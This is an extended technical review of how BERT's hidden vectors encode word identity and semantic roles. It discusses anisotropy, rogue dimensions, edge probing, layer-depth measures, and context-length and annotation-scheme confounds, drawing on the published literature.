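*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reports that random tokens from Wikipedia text have an average cosine of 0.51 at layer 11 of BERT and 0.37 at layer 12. If Ethayarajh is right that two occurrences of the same word are more similar than different words, raw self-similarity should be higher than this. The raw share should then be above roughly 51% at layer 11 and 37% at layer 12. These limits are approximate because the texts differ, but they are many times larger than 5%.

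ELMo's input layer gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so self-similarity there is exactly 1, as Ethayarajh notes. By his formula, MEV must also be 1.

One possible explanation is centring. Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the mean of the vectors, and the inequality does not hold for centred vectors. But centring would make the share unsuitable for Ethayarajh's question, because it removes the mean, which is the best single replacement for all the vectors. If the vectors for "onion" were very close together, with their small differences spread evenly over hundreds of directions, their mean would be an almost perfect replacement, but the first component of the centred vectors would account for very little of their variance.

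The written formula contains no centring step, and Ethayarajh's interpretation of a value of 1 as "perfect replacement" makes sense only without one. His tests of static embeddings also suggest that he did not centre the vectors. He used the first component of each word's vectors as a static embedding and compared the results with human ratings of word similarity. On the SimLex-999 benchmark, the embeddings from BERT's layer 1 scored 0.315, compared with 0.194 for GloVe and 0.239 for FastText, two older systems that give each word a fixed vector.

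Wang, Dong and Shang (2021) report in *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?* that the first component of a set of these representations points in almost the same direction as their average. If this also holds for the vectors of a single word, Ethayarajh's static embeddings were close to the word's average vector, which would explain their good scores. If the vectors had been centred first, each embedding would instead have been the direction in which the word's vectors vary most across contexts, and there is little reason to expect that direction to match human ratings.

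The number of contexts makes the 5% figure even harder to explain. With n vectors, the first component explains at least 1/n of the total, or 1/(n − 1) after centring. For a word with five contexts, the minimum is 20%, or 25% after centring. The average can fall below 5% only if a large share of the sampled words have more than 20 contexts.

It is unclear whether Ethayarajh centred the data for the published percentages or whether the statement about raw shares is a mistake. Running the calculation both ways on the same sentences would settle this. Either way, the percentages do not show that a static vector would be a poor replacement, because the raw share must be large without centring, and centring leaves the best static vector out of the calculation.

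### One coordinate out of 768

Cosine similarity also has the problem that a single large coordinate can dominate it. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98, but without the first coordinate they become 1 and −1, with a cosine of −1.

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is a sum in which each coordinate i contributes uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖), where the bars denote length. In the example, the first coordinate contributes 0.99 and the second −0.01. Timkey and van Schijndel broke down the average cosine similarity of random tokens in the same way, using 500,000 pairs from a sample of 85,000 Wikipedia tokens. They call the coordinates that dominate the result "rogue dimensions".

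These are some of their values for BERT, all unadjusted:

| Layer | Average cosine of random tokens | Share from the largest coordinate | Variance in cosines explained after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.066 | 15.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.224 | 79.0% | 58.0% |
| 4 | 0.283 | 78.1% | 45.9% |
| 6 | 0.382 | 79.2% | 34.3% |
| 8 | 0.326 | 66.8% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 0.396 | 81.7% | 11.9% |
| 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 4.6% |
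| 12 | 0.370 | 68.6% | 21.3% |

The third column shows that one coordinate accounts for most of the anisotropy from layer 2 upwards. At layer 11, it contributes about 0.45 of the total of 0.51. The other 767 coordinates together contribute only about 0.05 to 0.12 at any layer, including the layers not listed here. BERT's vectors lie in a cone mostly because they all have a large value in the same coordinate.

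For the last column, Timkey and van Schijndel computed the cosine between each pair of tokens with and without the largest coordinate, then squared the correlation between the two sets of results. At layer 11, the cosines without that coordinate explain less than 5% of the variance in the original ones, so which pairs count as similar depends almost entirely on one of the 768 coordinates.

That number seems to contain little information about meaning. In all four models that Timkey and van Schijndel examined, including GPT-2, the rogue dimensions react strongly to full stops, to the first position in the input, or to both. They also set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. In the last layer of GPT-2, removing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had very little effect. The mismatch between effect on cosine similarity and effect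 on predictions was smaller in BERT, so BERT may make some use of its large coordinate, but not in proportion to its effect on cosine similarity.

A large coordinate shared by all vectors still distorts self-similarity after a baseline is subtracted. Suppose that without this coordinate, two vectors of the same word have a cosine of 0.5 and two vectors of different words have a cosine of 0, so the adjusted self-similarity is 0.5. Adding a coordinate that has the same value in every vector, and whose magnitude equals the norm of the rest of the vector, raises the cosines to 0.75 and 0.5 and lowers the adjusted self-similarity to 0.25. The word now looks twice as context-specific, although the added coordinate contains no information about the context.

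In BERT, the average cosine similarity between random tokens' vectors rises from 0.07 at layer 0 to 0.51 at layer 11. If the whole rise came from a coordinate with the same value in every vector, that coordinate would cut adjusted self-similarity nearly in half. The real coordinate varies from token to token, so this estimate is rough, but part of the fall that Ethayarajh reports could come from how self-similarity is measured.

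### Which of the findings survive

Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's measurements after removing the five coordinates that contributed most to the average cosine. The average cosine between random tokens was then at most 0.25 at every layer of every model. Self-similarity was high at every layer, and intra-sentence similarity rose steadily with depth. They conclude that information about word identity persists throughout these networks.

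Ethayarajh's claim that words in the same sentence become less similar in BERT's higher layers therefore does not hold up. Removing five of the 768 coordinates reverses the result, and the mismatch between the measure and its baseline was already a reason to doubt it. GPT-2's last layer also no longer appears almost completely context-specific. After the rogue dimensions are removed, two occurrences of a word in that layer are clearly more similar than two random words.

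The claim that vectors become more context-specific with depth is better supported. Timkey and van Schijndel's result does not exclude a gradual decline in self-similarity, and Brunner and colleagues found, without relying on cosines, that the influence of other tokens grows with depth. But the decline is probably smaller than the adjusted cosines suggest. Brunner and colleagues also provide some independent support for the finding about stopwords, which Timkey and van Schijndel did not retest.

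Ethayarajh's benchmark scores need a similar correction. The SimLex-999 score of his static embeddings from BERT fell from 0.320 at layer 2 to 0.233 at layer 12, which might suggest that the upper layers lose information about word meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel ran a related test on four sets of human ratings, including SimLex-999. For each word, they averaged the vectors from 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. They then standardised the vectors, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate would dominate because of its scale.

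After standardisation, the later layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers, if not better. Standardisation improved the match in all the models, except in BERT's early layers. The apparent loss of word meaning in the later layers came largely from the effect of a few coordinates on cosine similarity. This test uses averages over hundreds of sentences, so it does not show how clearly a single hidden vector records the word.

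### Why the vectors share a direction

An older explanation traces anisotropy to rare words. Training raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of the others. Rare and unused tokens are hardly ever correct, so training keeps pushing their vectors in a consistent direction, and the whole set drifts away from the origin. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) attributes this explanation to Gao and colleagues and to Biś and colleagues. Biś and colleagues also found that subtracting the average vector makes the representations almost perfectly isotropic.

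Rare words don't seem to be the whole cause of anisotropy. Godey and colleagues tested several models that take characters or bytes as input, and so don't need a large vocabulary, and all were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. Those that also predict characters or bytes, and so have no rare words to push away, seemed even more anisotropic.

The effect also appears in speech and image models. In three families of speech models, the average cosine was at least 0.2 at every layer. Most of the image Transformers were anisotropic in some layers, although MiT was not. Most convolutional networks, which do not rely on attention in the same way, were close to isotropic.

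These comparisons point to the Transformer's design. Godey and colleagues fed random input embeddings to a single untrained BERT layer with randomly initialized weights. The average cosine similarity between the output vectors was slightly higher than between the input vectors. When they added the same vector to every input, more of the attention weight went to a few tokens as that vector grew.

Godey and colleagues then tracked queries and keys through the training of MultiBERT, a set of retrained copies of BERT with versions saved during training. In most attention heads, the average query and average key came to point in similar directions, typically in the first layers, or in opposite directions, typically in the last. Attention became sharper over the same period. They suggest that anisotropy may help a model focus on particular tokens.

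It is less clear how this would sharpen attention. Adding the same amount to every dot product of a query with the keys leaves the attention weights unchanged. Each of these dot products includes the dot product of the average query and the average key, so that term cancels out, however large it grows. A part shared by all the queries can still sharpen attention by favouring keys that differ from the average in a particular way, but it would favour the same tokens whichever word the query came from.

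Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they show correlation, not causation, and that sharp attention might be possible without anisotropy. Their averages also do not explain why so much of BERT's anisotropy comes from a single coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel cite work that traces such outlier coordinates to the scaling factors in LayerNorm or to position embeddings. LayerNorm is a plausible cause because it rescales each coordinate separately, whereas a general drift could lie in any direction.

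### Keeping words apart in a narrow cone

Vectors can be highly anisotropic, and so hard to tell apart by cosine, without losing word identity. Adding the same large vector c to every vector in a set moves all the cosines towards 1 and makes the set extremely anisotropic, but a linear probe can still give exactly the same answers. If it computed softmax(Ah + b) before, it only needs to replace b with b − Ac, because A(h + c) + b − Ac equals Ah + b. This is one reason why a trained map can recover most tokens from BERT's last layer, even though random tokens there have an average cosine of about 0.37.

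Hidden vectors can also be isotropic and contain no information about the words, as they would if a layer replaced each one with a vector pointing in a random direction.

A word can still be recoverable from its vector when its self-similarity is low. In an isotropic space of 768 dimensions, the cosines of random pairs of vectors cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.036, so two vectors with a cosine of 0.2 would stand out clearly. BERT's variation is concentrated in fewer directions, which weakens the contrast, but a modest similarity can still be enough to identify a word.

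Cai, Huang and colleagues argue in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) that the representations form separate clusters and are isotropic within them, even though the space as a whole is anisotropic. This can happen because vectors in a cluster far from the origin point in similar directions, even if they are spread evenly around the cluster's mean. For example, the vectors (10, 1), (10, −1), (11, 0) and (9, 0) all point in nearly the same direction. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which point evenly in four directions.

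In *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021), researchers tested this idea by using an algorithm to sort the vectors into clusters, then subtracting each cluster's mean. BERT's vectors became almost isotropic, but GPT-2's remained far from it. The GPT-2 result contradicts Cai and colleagues, and the researchers suggest that the disagreement may come from the earlier work's use of cosine similarity.

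In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus and Attieh (2024) argue that strict isotropy is incompatible with clusters and therefore conflicts with linear classification. If the clusters correspond to words or groups of words, pushing BERT's vectors towards perfect isotropy could make it harder for a linear probe to identify the word. Whether "onion" remains distinguishable from "carrot" at layer 12 depends on how far each word's vectors spread compared with the distance between the two groups, and the average cosine of random words does not measure either.

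## Where semantic roles become readable

To find out whether the vector for "onion" records that someone is chopping the onion, researchers train probes on sentences in which annotators have labelled the semantic roles. Researchers can't learn this from how close the vector stays to its input or how much it varies between sentences, because those are facts about the word rather than its role.

Tenney and colleagues introduced the usual method, edge probing, in *What do you learn from context?* and used it in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* to estimate how deep in BERT each kind of linguistic information becomes readable. The pipeline in the second title is the traditional series of separate programs for analysing text. One tags the parts of speech, the next works out the syntax, and later ones use the results to find semantic roles and coreference (which expressions refer to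 the same person or thing).

### Labelling one edge at a time

Linguists can draw the analysis of a sentence as a graph, in which labelled edges connect words and phrases. In "the chef chopped the onion", an edge with the label ARG1 connects "chopped" to "the onion". Edge probing takes the graph apart and predicts the label of each edge separately:

1. BERT, with its weights frozen, processes the whole sentence and produces hidden vectors at every layer.
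2. The experimenters mark one or two spans, such as "chopped" and "the onion".
3. A weighted sum over the layers gives one vector for each token in the spans.
4. A classifier receives those vectors, and no others, and predicts the label.

Tenney and colleagues used eight tasks. The sentence "In Lyon, the chef chopped the onion before she dropped it into a pan" could supply an example of each:

| Task | Marked spans | Label |
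|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "chopped" | past-tense verb |
| Constituents | "the onion" | noun phrase |
| Entities | "Lyon" | geopolitical entity |
| Dependencies | "chopped", "onion" | object |
| Semantic roles | "chopped", "the onion" | ARG1 |
| Proto-roles | "chopped", "the chef" | acts on purpose, is aware, and so on |
| Coreference | "the chef", "she" | same person |
| Relations | "onion", "pan" | thing and destination |

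Five of the tasks use the same annotated collection, OntoNotes 5.0. Dependencies, proto-roles and relations each have their own dataset, so comparing tasks sometimes also means comparing different kinds of text.

In the semantic role task, the probe receives a verb and a phrase and chooses the label for the phrase's role. This is easier than also having to find the phrase. The labels include numbered roles, such as ARG0 and ARG1, and modifiers, such as ARGM-TMP for a time ("today") and ARGM-PRP for a purpose ("to make soup").

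Proto-roles replace these labels with a list of properties, an approach that goes back to the linguist David Dowty. Given "chopped" and "the chef", the probe predicts whether the chef caused the event, acted on purpose, was aware of it, changed state, and so on. Several of these properties can hold at once. Some, such as sentience, depend mostly on the word, since a chef is sentient in any sentence, while others depend on the verb and on who does what to whom.

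Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, describe the original method's classifier. A learned projection first maps each token's vector to a new one. A small attention step then gives each token in the span a weight and adds up the weighted vectors, so a five-token phrase yields one vector, as a single word does. A two-layer network turns that vector into label scores.

This probe is nonlinear, but that may not matter much for semantic roles. Kuznetsov and Gurevych removed the pooling and the two-layer network, used only the first token of each word, and mapped the vectors straight to the labels. Their probe was still 96% accurate on English development data. They used a multilingual version of BERT-base and only five labels, all numbered roles, so their task was easier than Tenney and colleagues'. But a weighted sum is evidently enough to recover most of these roles from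 some combination of layers.

### Two estimates of depth

Tenney and colleagues summarise the depth of a task in two ways. One uses the weights from step 3. If hᵢ^(ℓ) is the hidden vector of token i at layer ℓ, and L is the number of layers, the classifier receives

hᵢ = γ Σ s_ℓ hᵢ^(ℓ), summed from ℓ = 0 to L

The mixing weights s_ℓ are positive and add up to 1, because they come from a softmax over L + 1 learned numbers. The scale γ is also learned. Each task has its own weights, which the probe learns along with everything else. A large weight on layer 10 suggests that layer 10 is useful for the task. The centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights:

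centre = Σ ℓ · s_ℓ

The other summary uses scores on sentences outside the training set. Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes for each task. The probe P₀ has access only to layer 0, P₁ to layers 0 and 1, P₂ to layers 0 to 2, and so on up to P_L, which has access to every layer. The differential score is the improvement from adding one more layer:

Δ_ℓ = Score(P_ℓ) − Score(P_ℓ₋₁)

The expected layer is the average layer weighted by these improvements:

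expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ, with both sums from ℓ = 1 to L

It is roughly the layer at which the probe first gets an example right, averaged over the examples it gets wrong at layer 0 and right by the top layer.

Suppose a model has four layers, and a probe for semantic roles learns mixing weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 for layers 0 to 4. The centre of gravity is 0.1 + 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.5. Suppose also that the five cumulative probes have F1 scores of 0.80, 0.86, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90, so adding layers 1 to 4 improves the score by 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 and 0. The expected layer is (0.06 + 0.06 + 0.03)/0.10 = 1.5, so the two measures of depth differ by a full layer for the same task and model.

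The low expected layer is consistent with mixing weights that favour layer 3. The expected layer is low because layer 1 is enough to classify most of the examples that can't be classified from layer 0. The mixing weights favour layer 3 because a probe with access to every layer does best with vectors that also work for the harder examples. BERT's residual connections encourage this, since the vector at layer 3 still contains much of what layers 1 and 2 added, and the probe can get most of that information from layer 3 alone.

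Both summaries can mislead. The expected layer does not reflect the size of the total improvement, so a task whose score rises from 0.89 to 0.90 can have the same expected layer as one whose score rises from 0.60 to 0.90. It also assumes that scores never fall. Tenney and colleagues note that a new layer can interfere with the probe and lower its score, and they observed this in the last one or two layers. Suppose the five scores in the example had been 0.80, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.86. The expected layer would be (0.10 − 0.16)/0.06 = −1, which is not a valid layer. Small drops at the top of a real model have less effect, but they always lower the estimate.

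The centre of gravity does not distinguish a probe that weights all layers equally from one that uses only layer 12. Both have a centre of 12, the middle of BERT-large's layers 0 to 24. The range of likely values is also narrow. Weights spread evenly over layers 9 to 20 have a centre of 14.5, only 2.5 layers above the middle.

Tenney and colleagues therefore also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the weights from a uniform distribution, which equals log(L + 1) minus the entropy of the weights. It is 0 when the weights are equal and, with four layers, reaches a maximum of 1.61 (using natural logarithms) when all the weight is on one layer. The four-layer example has a divergence of about 0.14, so its weights are more even than the peak at layer 3 might suggest.

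### The order of tasks in BERT

Tenney and colleagues report that, on both summary measures, the tasks follow the order of the traditional pipeline in BERT-large. Parts of speech come first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference.

For many tasks, however, the largest improvements in score come in layers 1 to 7 (relative depth 0.04 to 0.29), whereas the mixing weights are concentrated in layers 9 to 20 (0.38 to 0.83). Tenney and colleagues suggest that the early improvements come from shortcuts, since shallow statistics are enough to guess the correct label for many examples. When the weights are strongly concentrated, the largest ones fall on or just after the last layers that still improve the score, as one would expect if each layer passes most of its content to the next.

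Saying that "semantic roles become readable in the middle" therefore requires a criterion for "readable". Most of the roles that BERT's context helps to identify are probably readable well before the middle, but the layers most useful to a full probe for labelling them come later.

Syntactic tasks are also easier to localise than semantic ones, because their weights tend to be concentrated on a few layers. For proto-roles and relations, the weights are close to uniform, and the scores improve gradually through nearly all the layers. The centre of gravity for proto-roles must therefore be near layer 12, but this does not show that BERT-large works out proto-roles there. Tenney and colleagues leave open whether BERT has trouble representing these properties or whether semantic information is inherently harder to localise.

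Entity labelling follows the pipeline order less closely. The probe can label many entities at layer 1, because names such as "Lyon" need little context, but it needs much higher layers for others. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the improvements at higher layers may come from fine distinctions, such as the one between an organisation and a geopolitical entity.

BERT-base shows the same general order as BERT-large in half as many layers. The layers that matter for a task lie at about the same relative depth in both models, which Tenney and colleagues call a "stretching effect". This suggests that training spreads the work over however many layers are available, since a task that needed a fixed number of attention steps should appear at the same layer number in both models. A layer number therefore means little without the model's total number of layers.

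The pipeline results can show at which layer a role becomes readable, but not whether the role has replaced the word's identity in that layer's vector. This is because every cumulative probe has access to layer 0, as does the full probe that learns the mixing weights. If layer 15 had lost the word "onion" completely, the probe could still get it from layer 0 and combine it with role information from layer 15.

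### "He smoked Toronto"

The order in individual sentences can differ from the average over thousands of examples. Tenney and colleagues looked at BERT-base's predictions for some sentences layer by layer. One begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". In the lower layers, the entity probe labels "toronto" as a geopolitical entity, which would be right if the word referred to the city. The semantic role probe then settles on ARG1, the thing that got "smoked", or soundly beaten. After that, the entity probe's label changes to organisation, which fits the baseball team.

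In another sentence, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes first label "today" as a common noun, a date and a time modifier. Later they label "china today" as the name of a television network, and its role changes from time to agent (ARG0). In "he would not stop to help him either", the probe identifies "to help him" as a purpose in layers 5 to 7, and at layer 8 a coreference probe correctly labels "he" and "him" as different people.

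Tenney and colleagues conclude that BERT can use higher-level information, such as roles, to revise lower-level decisions, whereas a strict pipeline only passes results forwards. But the entity and role probes are separate classifiers, and the order in which their predictions stabilise does not show that one result influenced the other. Both could depend on other words that attention brings in, such as "playoffs" and "hits". Testing for an influence would require changing the role information inside BERT and checking whether the entity label also changed.

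Tenney and colleagues looked for sentences with at least two uncertain labels, because most annotations are easy (89% of part-of-speech tags are correct at layer 0). The examples show that BERT's layers can depart from the average order, but they are not a random sample, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Near and distant words

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the main results on BERT-base with seven of the eight tasks, leaving out part of speech. They dispute the interpretation because tasks differ in how far apart the relevant words usually are, and this distance alone could make one task appear deeper than another.

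They call this distance the context length. For a task with two spans, it runs from the start of the earlier span to the end of the later one. In "the chef chopped the onion", the context length for "chopped" and "the onion" is 2. In "the chef who had trained in Lyon chopped the onion", the agent is the whole phrase "the chef who had trained in Lyon", so the context length for the agent and "chopped" is 7.

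Slobodkin and colleagues calculated the expected layer from examples below a maximum length, then raised the maximum step by step. As the maximum rose, so did the expected layer for semantic roles, dependencies, coreference and relations. Semantic roles therefore have no single layer at which they become readable in BERT. The role of a phrase next to its verb tends to become readable at a lower layer than that of a phrase farther away.

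This can reverse the apparent order of two tasks. Suppose BERT settles short constituents at layer 2 and long ones at layer 6, and settles semantic roles at layer 3 when the phrase is near the verb and layer 7 when it is far away. Roles come one layer later in both the short and long cases. But if 90% of the constituents in the test set are long and 90% of the role examples have the phrase near the verb, the average layer is 5.6 for constituents and 3.4 for roles, so roles appear to come first by more than two layers.

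Slobodkin and colleagues found real cases of this kind. They grouped the examples by length into ranges of 0 to 2, 3 to 5, 6 to 8, and 9 or more. In every range, dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities. But if all the dependencies were at least 9 long and all the entities were 3 to 5 long, dependencies would have the higher expected layer. Similarly, semantic roles have a higher expected layer than constituents in every range, but a suitable choice of lengths would reverse the order.

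To compare two tasks fairly, one can give both the same distribution of lengths. Slobodkin and colleagues use a quantity from causal analysis, the natural direct effect. For tasks t₁ and t₂ it is

NDE = Σ_c (E[ℓ | c, t₂] − E[ℓ | c, t₁]) · P(c | t₁)

Here c is a range of lengths, E[ℓ | c, t] is the expected layer of task t within that range, and P(c | t₁) is the share of t₁'s examples that fall in the range. In the invented case, weighting by the constituents' lengths gives 0.1 × (3 − 2) + 0.9 × (7 − 6) = 1, the correct difference of one layer.

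On the real tasks, the correction sometimes greatly changed the difference between two tasks. One difference became more than 50 times as large, a change of 1.24 layers. Another shrank by 86%, or 0.73 layers, to about 0.12 layers. For some pairs of tasks, the order reversed.

Finally, they allowed each task to have any distribution of lengths and found 196 possible rankings of the seven tasks. This is the paper's most quoted result, but it is weaker evidence against the pipeline than it sounds. Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so about 96% of rankings are impossible whatever the lengths. The count also lets each task have its own extreme distribution, which no natural collection of text would have. The order of tasks is not arbitrary, but it isn't determined by whether a task is syntactic or semantic.

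Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah provide independent evidence that distance matters. They found that BERT needs deeper layers to track long-distance dependencies, such as agreement between a verb and a faraway subject. Agreement is syntactic, so it should come early if the kind of task determined the depth. But they also describe the same broad hierarchy as Tenney and colleagues, with surface features at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Depth therefore seems to depend on both distance and the kind of task.

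### Which theory of roles?

ARG0 and ARG1 come from PropBank, one of several schemes for labelling roles. Kuznetsov and Gurevych asked whether the choice of scheme changes the result. PropBank uses a few numbered roles for all verbs, and these roles follow syntax closely. VerbNet groups verbs by their grammatical behaviour and has about 30 roles, such as Agent, Beneficiary and Instrument. FrameNet describes types of situation, called frames, each with its own roles. The frame for buying includes a Buyer, a Seller and Money.

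They used the same English sentences with labels from all three schemes, so any differences in the results could not come from the text. The data contain 23,900 pairs of a verb and a phrase with a role. PropBank uses only 5 labels for these pairs, VerbNet 23 and FrameNet 189. They repeated the comparison on a smaller German collection. Unlike Tenney and colleagues, they learned one set of mixing weights for the verb and another for the word that has the role.

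For the word with the role, the weights hardly depended on the scheme and concentrated on the same layers as the weights for dependencies, the syntactic relations between words. For the verb, the scheme made a large difference. The weights for PropBank again concentrated on the layers associated with syntax, but those for VerbNet and FrameNet concentrated on lower layers, which were most useful for identifying the word itself. This makes sense because both schemes choose roles according to the type of verb, so a probe must identify the verb before it can distinguish a Buyer from an Agent.

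Like English PropBank, German PropBank uses numbered roles, but its annotators converted them from FrameNet-style labels and kept the numbers consistent within each frame. The weights for German PropBank verbs resembled those for VerbNet and FrameNet, not those for English PropBank. So the weights depended on how the annotators assigned the numbers, not on the name of the scheme.

These results suggest two corrections to the pipeline account. First, a probe for semantic roles uses both the identity or sense of the verb and the position of the phrase in the sentence structure, and a single set of mixing weights does not separate the two. Second, in the vector for a noun such as "onion", semantic role has no clear stage of its own after syntax. It can be read from the same layers as the fact that the onion is the object. Since objects of "chop" are nearly always ARG1, the two may even be the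 same information.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych also divided the proto-role task into eleven properties. On the verb's side, the weights showed no clear preference for any layers, as Tenney and colleagues had found. On the noun's side, some properties followed the pattern of dependencies and ordinary roles. Most of these were typical of agents, and nearly all go with being the subject. The almost uniform weights for proto-roles may therefore be partly an average over properties, only some of which a probe can localise.

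### Probing one layer at a time

Mixing weights also have a technical flaw. They depend on the length of each layer's vectors, because the probe multiplies the vectors by the weights. If one layer's vectors were a tenth as long as another's, the probe would need a weight ten times larger to give them the same influence. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, measured the lengths in BERT and in XLNet, a similar network. XLNet's input vectors are far shorter than those of its other layers, and the large weights that probes give them partly compensate for this. BERT's vectors are about the same length in every layer. The flaw is therefore less of a problem for the original results, though Fayyaz and colleagues warn that even small differences in length might affect them.

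They replaced the mixing weights with minimum description length, which evaluates each layer separately. Sending someone the correct labels for N examples takes N · log₂K bits if there are K equally likely labels and the receiver has no other information. If both sides have the hidden vectors and a probe can predict the labels from them, the sender needs fewer bits. The method also accounts for how much data the probe needs to learn the task. It trains the probe on a small part of the data, counts the bits needed to send the labels for the next part using the probe's predictions, then trains on both parts, and so on. A layer therefore scores well only if a probe can use it to learn the task accurately from little data. Compression is N · log₂K divided by the number of bits actually needed, so a value of 1 means that the vectors are no help.

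These are some of the values for BERT-base, without any further training:

| Layer | Dependencies | Semantic roles | Coreference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.99 | 7.93 | 2.74 |
| 2 | 9.49 | 10.42 | 3.11 |
| 4 | 12.75 | 12.45 | 3.59 |
| 6 | 14.45 | 13.73 | 3.95 |
| 7 | 14.95 | 13.94 | 4.14 |
| 8 | 15.25 | 13.88 | 4.43 |
| 9 | 14.34 | 13.27 | 4.58 |
| 10 | 13.17 | 12.54 | 4.49 |
| 12 | 11.06 | 11.46 | 4.09 |

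Encoding one of the task's 66 role labels would take about 6.04 bits if all labels were equally likely. With BERT's vectors, it takes 0.76 bits at layer 0, 0.43 at layer 7 and 0.53 at layer 12. Most of the reduction is already there at layer 0, before any context has entered the vectors, because a word's role can largely be predicted from the word itself. By layer 7, the remaining 0.76 bits have fallen by almost half.

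Semantic roles are most readable at layer 7, dependencies at layer 8 and coreference at layer 9, whereas the traditional pipeline puts dependencies before roles. By layer 4, 75% of the rise in readability from layer 0 to the peak has happened for roles, 73% for dependencies and 46% for coreference. Coreference comes later by this measure too, but there is no sign that BERT processes syntax before roles. This agrees with Kuznetsov and Gurevych, who found that a noun's role and its syntactic relation draw on the same layers.

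The peaks are also broad. For semantic roles, every layer from 5 to 9 is within 5% of the maximum, so the exact position of the peak means little.

Fayyaz and colleagues summarise each task by a centre of gravity, weighting the layers by compression instead of mixing weights. This choice is unfortunate because compression is high at every layer, which keeps the centre close to layer 6, the middle of the network. The centres calculated from their table are 6.3 for semantic roles and 6.5 for both dependencies and coreference, so the difference between roles and coreference, which is clear in the table, almost disappears.

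In the lower half of BERT-base, semantic roles become easier to recover with a probe as word identity fades. Above layer 7, roles and lemmas both become harder to recover, so the later layers are not simply exchanging word identity for role. Roles are still much easier to recover at layer 12 than at layer 0.

### The same order in other models

If the order of tasks reflected something basic about language, we might expect to find it in any network that learns to process text. Fayyaz and colleagues compared BERT with two other networks of the same size. XLNet predicts the words of a sentence in a shuffled order, and ELECTRA learns to detect which words another network has replaced. Averaged over tasks, linguistic information lies in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in deeper layers in ELECTRA.

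For semantic roles alone, compression peaks at layer 4 in XLNet and at layer 7 in both ELECTRA and BERT. ELECTRA differs from BERT mainly in keeping more of the information after the peak. At layer 12, ELECTRA has 86% of its peak compression, compared with 82% in BERT and 63% in XLNet. For coreference, ELECTRA peaks at layer 10, one layer later than BERT. The depth at which a role is easiest to read therefore depends partly on how the model was trained, even when the number of layers is the same.

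Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, question whether layers are the right thing to compare. Their probe, GridLoc, also accounts for a token's position in the sentence, the stage of the probe's training and the random seed that sets where training starts. They report regularities stronger than those across layers, and conclude that depth may not be the best way to explain how BERT works. Because mixing weights are learned in training, a one-layer gap between two tasks means nothing if two runs on the same task with different seeds can differ by as much.

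The same broad order has nonetheless appeared in newer models. *Echoes of BERT*, a version of Li and Subramani's study, tested eight English tasks on 25 models, from BERT to much larger ones such as Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2. It reports that syntax is most readable in early layers, entities and semantic roles in middle layers, and coreference and relations in later ones. The abstract of the version published in 2026, *Model Internal Sleuthing*, covers only word identity and inflection, so the eight-task result is less well supported than the results for lemmas.

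If the result holds, the order is not peculiar to BERT or to masked-word training. But it would answer Slobodkin and colleagues' objection only if the comparison also controlled for context length. Expressions that refer to the same person are often far apart in any text, and that alone could make coreference come late in all 25 models.

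## Separating a word's role from the word itself

Probes for semantic roles score well even at layer 0, because they can often predict a word's role from the word alone. A high score at a later layer is therefore not evidence that information about role has replaced information about identity, since the probe may still be using the word's identity.

Average accuracy obscures how well a probe identifies roles that depend on the sentence. Suppose 90 of the 100 nouns in a test set have the role that the word itself suggests. A probe that ignores the rest of the sentence gets those 90 right and the other 10 wrong. If a probe on a later layer gets 87 of the 90 and 8 of the 10 right, accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. This looks like a small improvement on information that was present from the first layer, but the number of correct answers on the 10 nouns whose role depends on the sentence has risen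 from 0 to 8.

### Nouns in unexpected roles

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained probes to distinguish the subjects of transitive verbs from their objects, using 864 nouns of each kind from a collection of grammatically annotated sentences. They trained one probe for each layer of BERT-base and one on the token embeddings alone, before BERT adds position information. Each probe had a hidden layer of 64 units.

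The token-embedding probe, whose only input is the word itself, also sorted the test nouns. A noun is a prototypical subject if the probe gives it more than a 50% chance of being a subject, and a prototypical object otherwise. A noun is in a non-prototypical role when its actual role differs from this classification, as when "onion" is the subject of "the onion chopped the chef".

For prototypical nouns, probe accuracy is high at layer 0 and stays high. For non-prototypical nouns, probes on the early layers wrongly predict the role the word usually has. They get better at identifying the correct role over the first half of the network, and Papadimitriou and colleagues describe the encoding as accurate only after the middle layers. GPT-2 behaves similarly.

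The low starting point is partly a result of how the nouns were chosen. Non-prototypical nouns are defined as ones the token-embedding probe gets wrong. Another probe with the same information would not make exactly the same mistakes, so some of the rise could come from this selection alone.

Their second experiment avoids the problem. They swapped the subject and object of ordinary sentences, so that "a girl raises her hand" became "a hand raises her girl", and ran the probes from the first experiment on both versions. Because both versions contain the same words, a probe that relied only on the word itself, or on the words that appear with it, would give "girl" the same label in both and be right only once. In the higher layers, the probes labelled both versions correctly with high accuracy. The test works even when the swapped sentence sounds natural, as with one about a painting that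 combines art and calligraphy, because no probe can get both versions right from the word alone.

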